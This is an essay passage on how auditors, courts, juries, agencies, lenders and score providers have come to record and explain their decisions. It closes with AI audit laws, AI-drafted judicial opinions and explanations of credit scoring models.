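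I think the objection limits Porter's thesis without refuting it. His cases are good evidence about who demanded rules and when, although many other differences between Britain and the United States might explain part of the contrast. Even the 1870 insurance law fits his thesis, because Parliament acted after a collapse. But the cases don't show that rules made decisions worse, and the returns that insurers had to file look like a clear improvement for anyone buying a policy.

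### A file that a stranger can follow

In an audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on them. Until the early 2000s, American auditors had wide discretion over how they documented this work. Under the professional standard, the quantity, type and content of the record were matters for their judgement. Enron and WorldCom then failed. Arthur Andersen had audited both companies, and its staff had shredded Enron documents. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors and set their standards.

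The central requirement of the PCAOB's *AS 1215* is that the audit file enable "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, the evidence and the conclusions. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The experienced auditor needn't know the company, but must have a reasonable understanding of auditing and have studied the industry. If the original auditor checked a sample of invoices, the file might record that he started with number 452 and took every 40th one after it, so that the experienced auditor can pull the same invoices.

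The auditor must also keep important information that contradicts his final conclusion, and record serious disagreements within the team and how they were resolved. Once he has closed the file, he may not remove anything from it, and anything he adds must carry a name, a date and a reason. The firm keeps the file for seven years. If the file doesn't show that he did a piece of work, his spoken assurance alone is not enough to prove it.

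The idea of the unconnected reader came from government auditing, where reviewers routinely checked audits in which they had taken no part. An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004) records how private auditors responded when the board adopted it. Some complained that the proposal had dropped the sentence about professional judgement. The board answered that auditors use judgement in nearly every part of their work, so it saw no need to keep repeating this. Others feared having to write down every conversation and passing thought. The board said they could leave out interim conclusions and early views based on incomplete information. An audit file is therefore closer to Reichenbach's rational reconstruction than to a full record of the auditor's thinking.

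The rule requires auditors to document more when a matter takes more judgement. An accounting estimate, such as how many customers will never pay their bills, takes more judgement than counting cash, so the auditor must document it more fully. A second auditor may still disagree with the estimate, but she can see what the first one relied on.

### When audits become ritual

The British accounting scholar Michael Power thinks that people expect too much of auditing. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), he describes how it spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can't watch a hospital treat its patients, so they check whether it has a system for monitoring treatment and whether the staff have filled in the forms. Hospitals learn to produce good forms, but the forms may stop reflecting the work, or staff may change the work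 to suit the forms. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a related argument, that demands for transparency can distort expertise. Power also noticed that when an audited organisation fails, people usually call for more auditing and seldom ask whether auditing works.

The German payments company Wirecard had passed its audits for about a decade when it admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. For several years its auditor, EY, reportedly relied on documents from the company and a trustee without asking the Singapore bank that was supposed to hold much of the money. EY had plenty of documents, but they all came from people who could have fabricated them. This supports Power's worry, but it is hardly an argument for less checking, because one letter to the bank might have exposed the fraud. An audit trail has to reach a source outside the company's control, just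 as the baker's books have to be checked against the miller's.

### Auditing the companies that build AI

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already had safety laws for the most advanced AI models, but neither required such audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

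The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From 2028, each company must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. Each year an outside auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with these duties, explain any important departures and assess its internal controls.

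Much of this comes from accounting. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, the fee can't depend on the findings, and the lead auditor signs the report. Skadden notes that the auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information he saw. But the company may make him read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, which could make it hard for him to keep a file that a second auditor could follow.

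In September 2026 California enacted AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any company to hire one. From 2029 only auditors on a state register may carry out what the law calls a covered AI audit, and they must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Their reports must disclose anything they couldn't examine, and they may not audit systems they helped to build. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of these requirements by following their own profession's rules. Auditors must use widely recognised standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and there may be few for AI. The governor signed a companion law, SB 813, at the same time, which sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive.

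Neither the Illinois audit nor a covered AI audit in California requires anyone to examine why a model gave a particular answer. A covered AI audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer assessed its models for catastrophic risks and kept to its plan. Power worried about this kind of auditing, in which the auditor inspects an organisation's system for checking itself. A financial auditor examines controls too, but also pulls invoice 452 and asks what it was for. If a model wrongly tells a woman that her mammogram is clear, the Illinois audit has no equivalent step that would lead the auditor to that answer. A California audit might come closer if another state law required a company to record reasons for each automated decision, because the auditor could then check whether the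 company had a working system for doing so.

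## How courts came to explain their judgments

Until the early 2000s, American auditors could decide how much of their reasoning to write down. European judges had a similar freedom for centuries, and medieval legal textbooks advised them not to write down any of their reasoning.

The advice came from canonists, specialists in Church law who developed much of the written procedure that medieval courts used. In 1199 Pope Innocent III noted, in a letter that became part of that law, that judges did not customarily state everything that had moved them. The canonist Hostiensis, who died in 1271, argued that a cautious judge would give no reasons, since none were required and a bad one could make his sentence void. In the next century Johannes Andreae called judges who explained themselves fools, because they might easily write down a bad reason and leave out a good one that would have been enough.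 *La non-motivation des décisions judiciaires dans l'ancien droit* (Dauchy and Demars-Sion, 2004) traces this warning through a long line of canonists and into Flemish manuals of the sixteenth century.

For example, suppose a judge correctly awards a field to a farmer who holds a valid deed, but writes in his judgment that the farmer has worked the field for thirty years, when the witnesses said twenty. The loser can now attack the judgment for that error, even though the deed alone would have supported it. If the judge had written only that the field belonged to the farmer, the loser would have had much less to attack.

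The canonists allowed a few exceptions. A judge who dismissed a claim because the claimant had drafted it badly had to say so, presumably so that nobody would think the claimant had lost on the merits. He also had to give his reasons for excommunicating someone. Guillaume Durand, who died in 1296, added that a judge who overturned a decision on appeal should explain why, so that people would know the first judge wasn't to blame if new evidence had changed the result.

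### The silence of the Parlement of Paris

The Parlement of Paris, the French king's highest court, at first gave reasons of a sort by recording what the parties had and had not proved. It began to drop this practice in the late thirteenth century and had stopped by the 1330s. A manual for its judges from about 1336 told them to use stock phrases instead. Its author, who seems to have been an experienced judge himself, thought it better to keep chattering outsiders ignorant of the grounds of a judgment than to let them weigh those grounds.

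Dauchy and Demars-Sion found no royal law on whether French judges could give reasons, and they conclude that the judges' silence was only a custom. Historians have often written that the law forbade reasons. A royal ordinance of 1344 did swear judges to secrecy, and by 1549 the fine for breaking it was 10,000 livres. But the secret covered the opinions of individual judges, and a court can withhold those while still publishing the grounds of its decision. Dauchy himself had once written that the 1344 ordinance banned reasons, but he changed his mind after Demars-Sion disagreed and the two went back through the texts together.

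The court itself wanted to keep the practice so that nobody could cite its past decisions against it. Much of French law consisted of local customs not yet written down, and the judges in Paris often faced rules that were obscure or contradicted one another. The fourteenth-century legal writer Jacques d'Ableiges warned against treating the court's judgments as examples to follow, because the court could do the opposite whenever it pleased.

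People outside the courts were less happy with judgments that gave no reasons. The nobility asked for reasoned judgments at a national assembly in 1560, and the commoners did so in 1614, but neither group got them. As late as 1771 the jurist Daniel Jousse defended withholding reasons as the surest way to avoid quibbling.

### Four parts to every judgment

The French Revolution ended the custom. On 16 August 1790 the National Assembly passed a decree reorganising the courts, which the king approved on 24 August. The *Texte du décret sur l'organisation judiciaire*, in Archives parlementaires, required every judgment, at first instance or on appeal, to contain four parts: the names of the parties; a precise statement of the questions of fact and law; the established facts and the reasons that had determined the decision; and the order itself.

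Before the decree, a court deciding a dispute over wine might have written only this (the case is imaginary):

> The court orders Martin to pay Durand 40 livres.

After it, the court had to write something more like this:

> Durand, a wine merchant, claims 40 livres from Martin, an innkeeper. Did Martin receive sound wine, and must a buyer pay for wine that later turns sour? Two carters tasted the wine when they delivered it and found it good. A buyer bears the loss of goods that spoil in his own cellar. The court orders Martin to pay Durand 40 livres.

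Martin still loses, but now he knows what to dispute. He could bring a witness who saw the carters drinking something else, or argue that the court got the rule about spoiled goods wrong.

The rest of the decree shows how little the Assembly trusted judges. It abolished the sale of judgeships, made judges stand for election every six years and forbade courts to make general rules. Judges who thought a law needed interpreting had to ask the legislature. It is harder for a judge to replace the statute with his own preferences when he has to write down the question of law and his answer. This fits Porter's description of accountants and army engineers, who wrote down their methods because powerful outsiders distrusted them.

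### Spoken reasons in England

English judges commonly explained their decisions aloud in court, while reporters took notes that other lawyers could read, but judges had no general duty to give reasons. *The judicial duty to give reasons* (2000) records that by 1661 lawyers were using a Latin maxim that judges are not bound to explain their decisions. Reasons had never been an essential part of a court's official record, and the article mentions that the maxim may have arisen because people wrongly inferred from this that judges didn't have to give any.

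Edward Coke, later chief justice, wrote in 1602 that wise judges study all the reasons in a case, "but in their judgments express not any". He was discussing the official record, which he feared would grow enormously long and lose some of its authority if it included reasons. He did not oppose publishing reasons, since the passage comes from the preface to one of his own volumes of law reports, which are full of them. *The Court of Appeals of Maryland, A History* makes the same mistake when it takes him to mean that judges should never give reasons at all.

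The best-known English advice against giving reasons is a remark attributed to Lord Mansfield, the leading judge of the eighteenth century. He supposedly told the new governor of a West Indian island, who would have to act as a judge there, to decide promptly and never explain, because "your decisions may be right, but your reasons are sure to be wrong". The quotations website WIST takes this wording from a book of legal anecdotes published in 1867, 74 years after Mansfield died, so he may never have said it. The argument is close to that of Hostiensis. A sensible man with no legal training might often see who ought to win, then spoil the decision by inventing a rule to support it.

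Some American judges resented being told to give written reasons for their decisions. California's Supreme Court refused when the state legislature tried to require them. Justice Stephen Field replied in 1859 that legislators had no more right to demand reasons for judgments than judges had to demand reasons for statutes.

By the end of the 1990s English courts had recognised a general duty to give reasons, with exceptions for matters such as routine procedural rulings. In one of the leading cases, *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), the buyers of a flat sued the firm that had valued it, and the two sides' experts disagreed about whether the building had structural problems. The trial judge said that he preferred the defence's experts but didn't explain why. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because, without his reasons, it couldn't tell whether he had chosen the wrong experts.

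### The jury

In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (2009) points out that courts usually prohibit jurors from giving reasons for a verdict. Twelve people may agree that a man is guilty without agreeing why. Schauer also compares the jury to the secret ballot, since both normally prevent outsiders from examining why people decided as they did.

In the United States, courts long refused to hear jurors' evidence about what had happened in the jury room. In 2017 the Supreme Court made an exception for racial bias in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado*. After the trial, two jurors had reported that another juror argued for guilt because the defendant was Mexican. The verdict showed no sign of this, so nobody outside the jury room would have known without their report.

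A French deputy named Goupil had foreseen this sort of problem in 1790. The Archives parlementaires record that on the day of the decree on reasoned judgments, the Assembly also debated a plan for juries aboard naval ships. Some supporters wanted no written record of the proceedings, arguing that jurors judge partly by the accused man's face and bearing. Goupil answered that fear and shame can make an innocent man look guilty. He said that a juror could commit murder by verdict and the procedure would leave no trace of the crime. He added that if a witness had lied, nobody could discover it afterwards.

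The Assembly accepted his amendment, which required the clerk to write down the proceedings before the jury, including the testimony, and attach the record to the ship's muster roll. This met only part of Goupil's objection. A later reader could identify a lying witness from the record but couldn't tell whether the jurors had believed him.

French and Belgian law later made it a principle that juries need not give reasons for their verdicts. Belgian courts told jurors that the law did not require them to explain how they had reached their personal conviction. They only had to ask themselves, in silence, what impression the evidence had made on them.

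A Belgian jury convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering the politician André Cools and attempting to murder Cools's companion. The judge had asked the jurors 32 yes-or-no questions about the defendants, but only four concerned Taxquet. He couldn't tell from their answers which evidence had counted against him. Some of the evidence against him came from an anonymous informant whom he couldn't question. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that his trial had been unfair, and its Grand Chamber, which rehears the most important cases, agreed in 2010.

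In *Taxquet v. Belgium*, the Grand Chamber accepted juries that give no reasons, as long as other safeguards, such as precise questions from the judge, let the accused understand the verdict. People sometimes describe the ruling as requiring every jury to give reasons. Burd and Hans (2018) write in *Reasoned Verdicts* that Belgium and France went further than they had to. From 2009 Belgian jurors reached a verdict alone and then met the three judges, who helped them write down reasons for it. In France, where judges and lay jurors deliberate together, the presiding judge has written the reasons since 2011. The Belgian method in particular resembles Reichenbach's rational reconstruction, because the judges helped justify a decision they hadn't seen the jurors make.

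### What Spanish juries write

Spain requires more of jurors than either country. When it brought back the jury in the 1990s, it required a written explanation from the start. The judge gives the nine jurors a list of factual questions. A finding against the accused needs seven votes, and one in the accused's favour needs five. The jurors must then briefly explain why they found each fact proved or not proved, and they can ask the clerk of the court to help with the wording. The judge checks the result, and a higher court can overturn the verdict if the jurors' reasons are inadequate.

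The quality of juries' reasons varies a great deal. At one trial the defence claimed that a fatal stabbing was an accident. The jury answered that the number and type of wounds showed there had been a struggle. It also inferred intent from the defendant's use of a knife, because he was so much bigger than the victim that he could have overcome him without one. A judge could check each of these points against the medical evidence. Another jury acquitted a defendant and gave only the word "witnesses" as its reason.

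Spanish judges disagree about how much explanation to demand from juries. Some want a full account of how the jury dealt with each fact, while others accept a general reference to the evidence. Judges who demand a lot may overturn acquittals because jurors write badly, but those who demand little let through answers like "witnesses", from which the prosecutor learns almost nothing. Burd and Hans would keep verdicts without reasons for now, partly because they suspect that jurors decide first and look for reasons afterwards. They found no study that directly compared the different kinds of verdict.

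### Why a reason reaches beyond the case

Schauer argues that courts might also prefer silence because a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain implies that he would carry one on other days with the same forecast.

In one of Schauer's legal examples, a father sued a company after his son suffocated in a pile of sand on its land. He relied on a rule that makes landowners liable for an "attractive nuisance", a danger that tempts children to come and play. The California Supreme Court ruled against him and explained why sand piles in general are not attractive nuisances, though it could have announced only the result. Because of that explanation, another family whose child died in a sand pile would probably lose too, even though the judges knew nothing about the child, the pile or how easily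 the landowner could have fenced it off.

Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people plan around it. A landowner who reads the decision may decide not to build a fence, and a lawyer may advise a family not to sue. A court can still go back on its reason, but it is then expected to explain why. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce private agreements that barred Black people from buying homes. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection restricts only the government, so the Court reasoned that a private agreement becomes the government's act when a court enforces it. By that reasoning, a homeowner's choice of guests would also become an act of government if he asked the police to remove someone. The Court was unwilling to go that far and avoided mentioning *Shelley* in later cases.

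Schauer's argument also makes the Parlement of Paris look less eccentric. It faced many unwritten customs, and any reason it gave in one case might have constrained it in another that it couldn't foresee. Its judges kept their flexibility, but everyone else had to guess how they would rule next. Modern courts make the same choice more selectively. In the term that began in October 2006, the US Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions and decided 73 cases with full opinions. It turned down nearly all the rest without explanation, and lawyers may not treat such a refusal as approval of the lower court's decision.

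### Do opinions only rationalise?

All this assumes that the published reasons matter to the decision. The legal realists, a group of American lawyers most active in the 1920s and 1930s, doubted that. They thought that a judge typically senses right away who should win, perhaps because one side seems to deserve it, and only then looks for rules and precedents to support that result. Her opinion would then be low in faithfulness even if everything it said about the law were correct. Schauer thinks that many judicial opinions, maybe most, are not fully candid about how the judge reached the decision. He adds that lawyers widely accept a milder version of the realist claim, that opinions make choices look as if earlier cases had compelled them.

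Part of Schauer's evidence is that judges talk about judgments that "will not write". A judge makes up her mind, then finds when she drafts the opinion that she can't make the argument work. Schauer takes this as a sign that judges decide the result before they find the reasons, and it surely is. But it also suggests that the search for reasons sometimes fails, and a judge who can't find a respectable argument for her first impression may have to change her mind. Psychologists have run experiments on judges that bear on how often this happens.

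The duty to publish reasons can be useful even if it never changes the judge's mind. A judge can get the facts wrong, state the law wrongly, or misapply the right law to the right facts. If the judge writes only "claim dismissed", an appeal court can't tell which of these mistakes was made, if any. If the judge gives reasons, the loser can point to the sentence that contains the mistake. Even if the trial judge first disliked the claimant's manner, the appeal judges need to know only whether the law and the evidence support the result, as with Miss Improper's verdict against Mansour.

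Appeals work less well against a clever and dishonest judge. If she takes a bribe in a case that could reasonably go either way, she can write a sound opinion for whoever paid her. *The judicial duty to give reasons* concedes this point, but the bribe would be just as hard to find if she wrote nothing. Written reasons limit which rulings she can sell, because in a one-sided case an opinion for the wrong side would look odd to anyone who knew the law.

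### Reasons drafted by AI

In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew opinions that cited nonexistent material. Neals explained that a law student working for him had used generative AI against his office's policy, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). A clerk in Wingate's office had also used generative AI. Both offices had published the opinions without their usual checks.

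Lawyers in the two cases were able to notice the errors because the opinions were public and cited their sources. If the judges had issued bare orders, the lawyers would have had nothing to look up. heise online's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments* reports that both judges removed the faulty opinions from the record so that nobody would later rely on them as precedents. That precaution is sensible if reasons commit a court beyond the case, but it also made it harder for the public to see what had gone wrong. Wingate's opinion remained in the record only because one of the parties had attached a copy to a filing.

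Later that month the office that administers the federal courts issued interim guidance. It told courts to review everything AI generates and to be wary of delegating "core judicial functions" such as deciding cases, according to The Washington Times (2025). It also suggested that judges consider disclosing their use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), from the judiciary of England and Wales, holds judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name, but doesn't generally oblige them to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment.

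News summaries on Feedbagel's *US Judge Withdraws Decision Due to AI-Like Errors in Legal Opinion* mention similar problems elsewhere. They report that a junior judge in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh used fake AI-generated court orders, and that India's Supreme Court threatened legal consequences. They also mention an investigation by two Californian news organisations, which found that courts there were using AI to draft orders without telling the people in the case.

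Clerks have long drafted opinions for judges who had already decided. One difference between a clerk and a language model is that a clerk can tell the judge when no convincing opinion can be written for her decision. A language model will usually produce several fluent pages justifying a ruling for either the landlord or the tenant. If a judge decides first and has AI write the reasons, she may lose the warning she would have got from failing to write them herself. Checking that every cited case exists, as the guidance requires, would not replace that warning.

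Arbitrators, the private judges whom parties to a contract can choose instead of a court, have never had as strong a tradition of giving reasons. Under the American Arbitration Association's commercial rules, an arbitrator need not explain an award unless the parties ask for reasons in advance or the arbitrator thinks them appropriate. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) tells arbitrators not to hand their decisions over to AI and holds them responsible for the whole award, whatever tools they used.

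The American Arbitration Association has gone further, introducing an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The system assesses the claims and drafts an award with reasons, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and signs. The signature makes the arbitrator responsible for the award, but the losing party can't tell from it whether the arbitrator worked through the evidence or only read the draft.

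## When officials, lenders and software must say why

Most decisions that upset people's lives never reach a judge or an arbitrator. Officials decide how long prisoners stay locked up and where builders may build, and lenders reject millions of loan applications. During the twentieth century, courts and legislatures began to require some of these officials and lenders to give reasons too, and several of the resulting rules now cover decisions that software makes or influences.

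### An agency cannot change its reasons in court

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). In 1937 the Federal Water Service Corporation, which owned water, gas and electricity companies, began seeking the Commission's approval to reorganise. While the Commission considered a series of plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the final plan, those shares would have had a book value of about $1.16 million. The Commission found no fraud, but it approved the plan only after the company amended it to make the managers give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest.

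The Commission said it was applying principles that courts had already laid down for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found no such principle in the cases. Courts had never stopped managers from buying their company's shares merely because they were managers. The Commission's lawyers then argued, more persuasively, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that the Commission knew from long experience how this could harm other investors. The Court agreed that the Commission could have made a rule on those grounds. But the Commission hadn't mentioned them in its order, so its lawyers couldn't use them to defend it.

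American courts are stricter with agencies than with each other or with Congress. An appeal court will uphold a lower court's correct decision even if that court gave the wrong reason, and *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in The Yale Law Journal, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. The *Chenery* judgment treats agencies differently because Congress had given the Commission, not the courts, the job of deciding what was fair to investors. If judges invented a policy reason that the Commission hadn't given, they would be making the policy themselves.

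Justice Hugo Black dissented with two colleagues. He thought the Commission's grounds were clear enough and that the Court was sending the case back only for a wordier explanation. He warned that judges who kept demanding detail could leave agencies in "a quagmire of minutiae". He had a point, because the Commission reached the same result again, this time citing its own experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947. The managers still lost, but the Commission had now publicly committed itself to a reason that other companies could read.

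An agency must therefore give its reasons to the people its order affects and to the court that reviews it. It can usually keep its internal discussions private, because judges seldom ask what officials were really thinking. The Supreme Court made an exception in 2019, when it rejected the Commerce Secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. He had said the question would help to enforce voting rights, but the evidence showed that he had wanted it before he looked for a reason.

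### Four murderers and the Home Secretary

English law moved more cautiously. *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993), a House of Lords case, concerned four prisoners serving life sentences for murder, the only sentence a judge could pass for that crime. Most such prisoners were eventually released. The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for prisons, took confidential advice from the judges and set a minimum number of years for punishment and deterrence. The four men could work out from the dates of their first parole reviews that he had chosen 15, 12 and 11 years for three of them and at most 20 for the fourth, but nobody would tell them why.

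Lord Mustill, whose speech the other judges adopted, accepted that English law recognised no general duty to give reasons for official decisions, but he thought it plainly unfair to refuse them to these prisoners. A murderer got a review date without any explanation ("The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that"), whereas an armed robber hears the judge explain his sentence in open court.

The government argued that the men already knew the facts of their crimes and could deduce the reasons from them. Mustill answered that they didn't know how the Home Secretary had interpreted those facts, or what else he had read. Suppose the Home Secretary added two years because he believed, wrongly, that a killer had planned the attack for weeks. The prisoner might have a receipt showing that he bought the knife that morning for work, but he wouldn't know that anyone needed to see it, and a court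 couldn't spot the mistake either.

The Lords decided that prisoners should learn the gist of the judges' advice in time to reply to it, and the Home Secretary's own reasons afterwards. The documents themselves could stay confidential, as could the judges' comments on other matters, such as how dangerous a prisoner was. In 2002 the Lords ruled that a minister could not set these minimum terms at all, according to *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Anderson* (2002), a summary by the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association.

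Since fairness depends on the circumstances, officials outside prisons have had to guess when they owe reasons. *The age of reasons* (Dobson, 2007) quotes a judge named Sedley on the arguments for and against requiring them. Giving reasons can make officials concentrate on the right questions, and it can reveal errors that people could challenge in court. But it can also burden officials, make a divided committee pretend to agree, and require people to explain value judgements that they can't put into words. In Sedley's case, a dental institute wanted to know why a panel of academics had rated its research poorly, and the court decided that the panel did not have to explain. Polanyi would have recognised the difficulty of explaining such a judgement, but without an explanation the institute could not tell trained judgement from carelessness.

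Courts demand more explanation when officials make an unexpected decision. In *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council and Another* (2017), councillors had allowed a football ground on protected Green Belt land against the advice of their own planning officers, and the Court of Appeal held that they had to say why. Later that year, the Supreme Court approved this approach but confirmed that councils have no general common-law duty to give reasons for granting planning permission (Cornerstone Barristers, 2018).

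English courts also distrust reasons given late. In one of Dobson's examples, London firefighters lost their jobs for using their positions for private gain. The government minister who heard their appeals replaced the dismissals with lighter penalties "in the interests of justice". The fire authority sued, and a year after the decision the government produced a fuller explanation. The judge quashed the minister's decisions because he couldn't be sure that these had been the reasons at the time, though he did not question the witness's honesty. A post hoc explanation of a neural network raises the same doubt about whether the stated reasons were the actual ones.

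### Why the lender refused

American lenders have a much more definite duty. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating against women. In 1976 it extended the Act to race, religion and other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Discrimination is harder to hide if a lender must give some other reason and the applicant can check whether it is true. An honest reason also shows the applicant what to improve.

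A lender normally has 30 days to send the reasons or to tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The central rule, reproduced on BankersOnline, a forum for bank staff, is that the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender may not simply cite its internal standards or write that the applicant's score was too low. It can use a sample form, reprinted on the regulations site CustomsMobile, with boxes to tick for reasons such as "Bankruptcy" and "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report".

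In its official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender uses a scoring system, every reason must be a factor that the system scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

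Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with five factors and a cut-off of 200 points. The commentary allows the lender to compare a rejected applicant with people who only just passed, among other methods, and report the factors on which she scored furthest below their average.

| Factor | Applicant's record | Her points (maximum) | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 85% | 15 (60) | 45 | 30 |
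| Late payments in two years | Two | 35 (75) | 60 | 25 |
| Time in current job | One year | 25 (45) | 35 | 10 |
| Age of oldest account | Nine years | 45 (50) | 35 | None |
| Recent credit applications | None | 30 (30) | 27 | None |
| **Total** | | **150 (260)** | **202** | |

She misses the cut-off by 50 points. The lender would report that she uses too much of her available credit and has paid late, and perhaps that she has not been in her job long. It may keep the points, the averages and the cut-off secret.

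The commentary also allows a comparison with the average for all applicants. If that average were 48 for card use and 70 for late payments, her shortfalls would be 33 and 35, and late payments would come first. Here only the order changes, but on a scorecard with a dozen factors, the choice of comparison could determine which ones the letter lists.

The letter can be accurate and still mislead her about what to do. If she paid off her cards, she would gain 45 points and reach 195, and the lender would turn her down again.

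### When the factors interact

In that scorecard the points add up, so the number she loses for card use doesn't depend on her job. In many machine-learning models, though, the effect of one feature can depend on another. Such a model might start each applicant at 220, subtract 40 for late payments, and subtract another 60 only if she both uses most of her card limits and is new in her job. The same woman has all three features, so she scores 120, below the cut-off of 200.

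The lender could rank the reasons by changing one feature at a time. The applicant would gain 60 points with lower card use, 60 with a longer time in her job, and 40 with no late payments. This ranks late payments last, but it counts the same 60 points twice, once for card use and once for time in her job.

It could instead divide the shared penalty equally, which gives 30 points each to card use and time in the job. Late payments now come first, with 40. Shapley values, a popular method borrowed from game theory, produce this split. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score. With 20 features there are about a million combinations to try, so software usually estimates the result.

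The arithmetic behind both lists is correct, but a lender that sent only the top reason would send a different letter depending on the method. The most accurate reason would be "high card use by someone new in her job", but the sample form has no box for a combination. The commentary permits other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. But those two compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and this model doesn't give card use any points of its own.

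Federal guidance once dealt with complex models directly. The CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders owed specific reasons even if they used complex algorithms, and took the position that a lender couldn't use not understanding its own model as an excuse. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) added that ticking the nearest box on the sample form wasn't enough if the box was inaccurate. For example, if a model rejected someone because of her occupation, giving "insufficient income" as the reason would probably break the rule.

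The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both documents as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation, and the commentary on scoring systems was still in place in August 2026. The withdrawal removed an official statement of how the old rule applies to new models, which gives lenders slightly more room to argue that a model is too complicated to explain. I doubt that argument would succeed, since neither the Act nor the regulation makes an exception for complicated models.

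### A secret score at sentencing

A person refused a credit card in Wisconsin is entitled to more specific reasons for her credit score than Eric Loomis got for the risk score mentioned at his sentencing. Police had linked Loomis to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from an officer. Before sentencing, officials gave the judge a report from COMPAS, a program that uses a questionnaire and criminal records to estimate whether someone will reoffend. It rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned this and sentenced him to six years in prison.

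The company that sold COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't find out how the program had weighed his answers. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this secrecy had not made his sentencing unfair, because he could check the program's input answers and records for errors and the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

The court did bar judges from using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required them to state other factors that independently support the sentence. Each report must also include a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest the program may overrate the risk of minority offenders.

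The compromise is awkward because the judge has to explain the sentence to the defendant, but nobody has to explain the score to either of them. If the score makes no difference to the sentence, the judge hardly needs to see it, and if it does, the defendant can challenge that part of the decision only by correcting the inputs. The warning helps less than it seems to, because a judge who reads that a score may be too high for some defendants still doesn't know whether it is too high for this one, or by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court itself didn't understand COMPAS well enough, after her colleagues had refused to let the company file a brief about it.

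### A ten-euro phone contract

The European Union has gone further in making scores transparent. Its data-protection law, the GDPR, lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a significant decision about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular result.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on how an automated credit assessment must be explained (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer might not pay. The court ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, in a form that an ordinary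 person could understand. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a mathematical formula or a detailed list of every step would not.

This kind of explanation handles interacting factors rather well. The woman who scored 120 would pass if she had no late payments and either lower card use or a longer time in her job. Either combination would raise her score to 220. No other pair of changes would get her past 200, so late payments matter in every pair that works, although the first ranking put them last. A lender can find this out by rerunning the model with altered data, without deciding how to divide the 60 points. It still has to choose which alternatives to mention, and there may be hundreds if the model is complicated.

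The agency cannot refuse to explain just by claiming a trade secret. If it thinks a full answer would reveal one, it must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it, if any, the customer may see.

The duty fell on the agency that produced the score as well as the phone company that used it. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA (2023), the court had ruled that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the business that receives the score relies heavily on it. On the American sample form, by contrast, the lender tells the applicant that the credit bureau "played no part in our decision" and can't supply the reasons.

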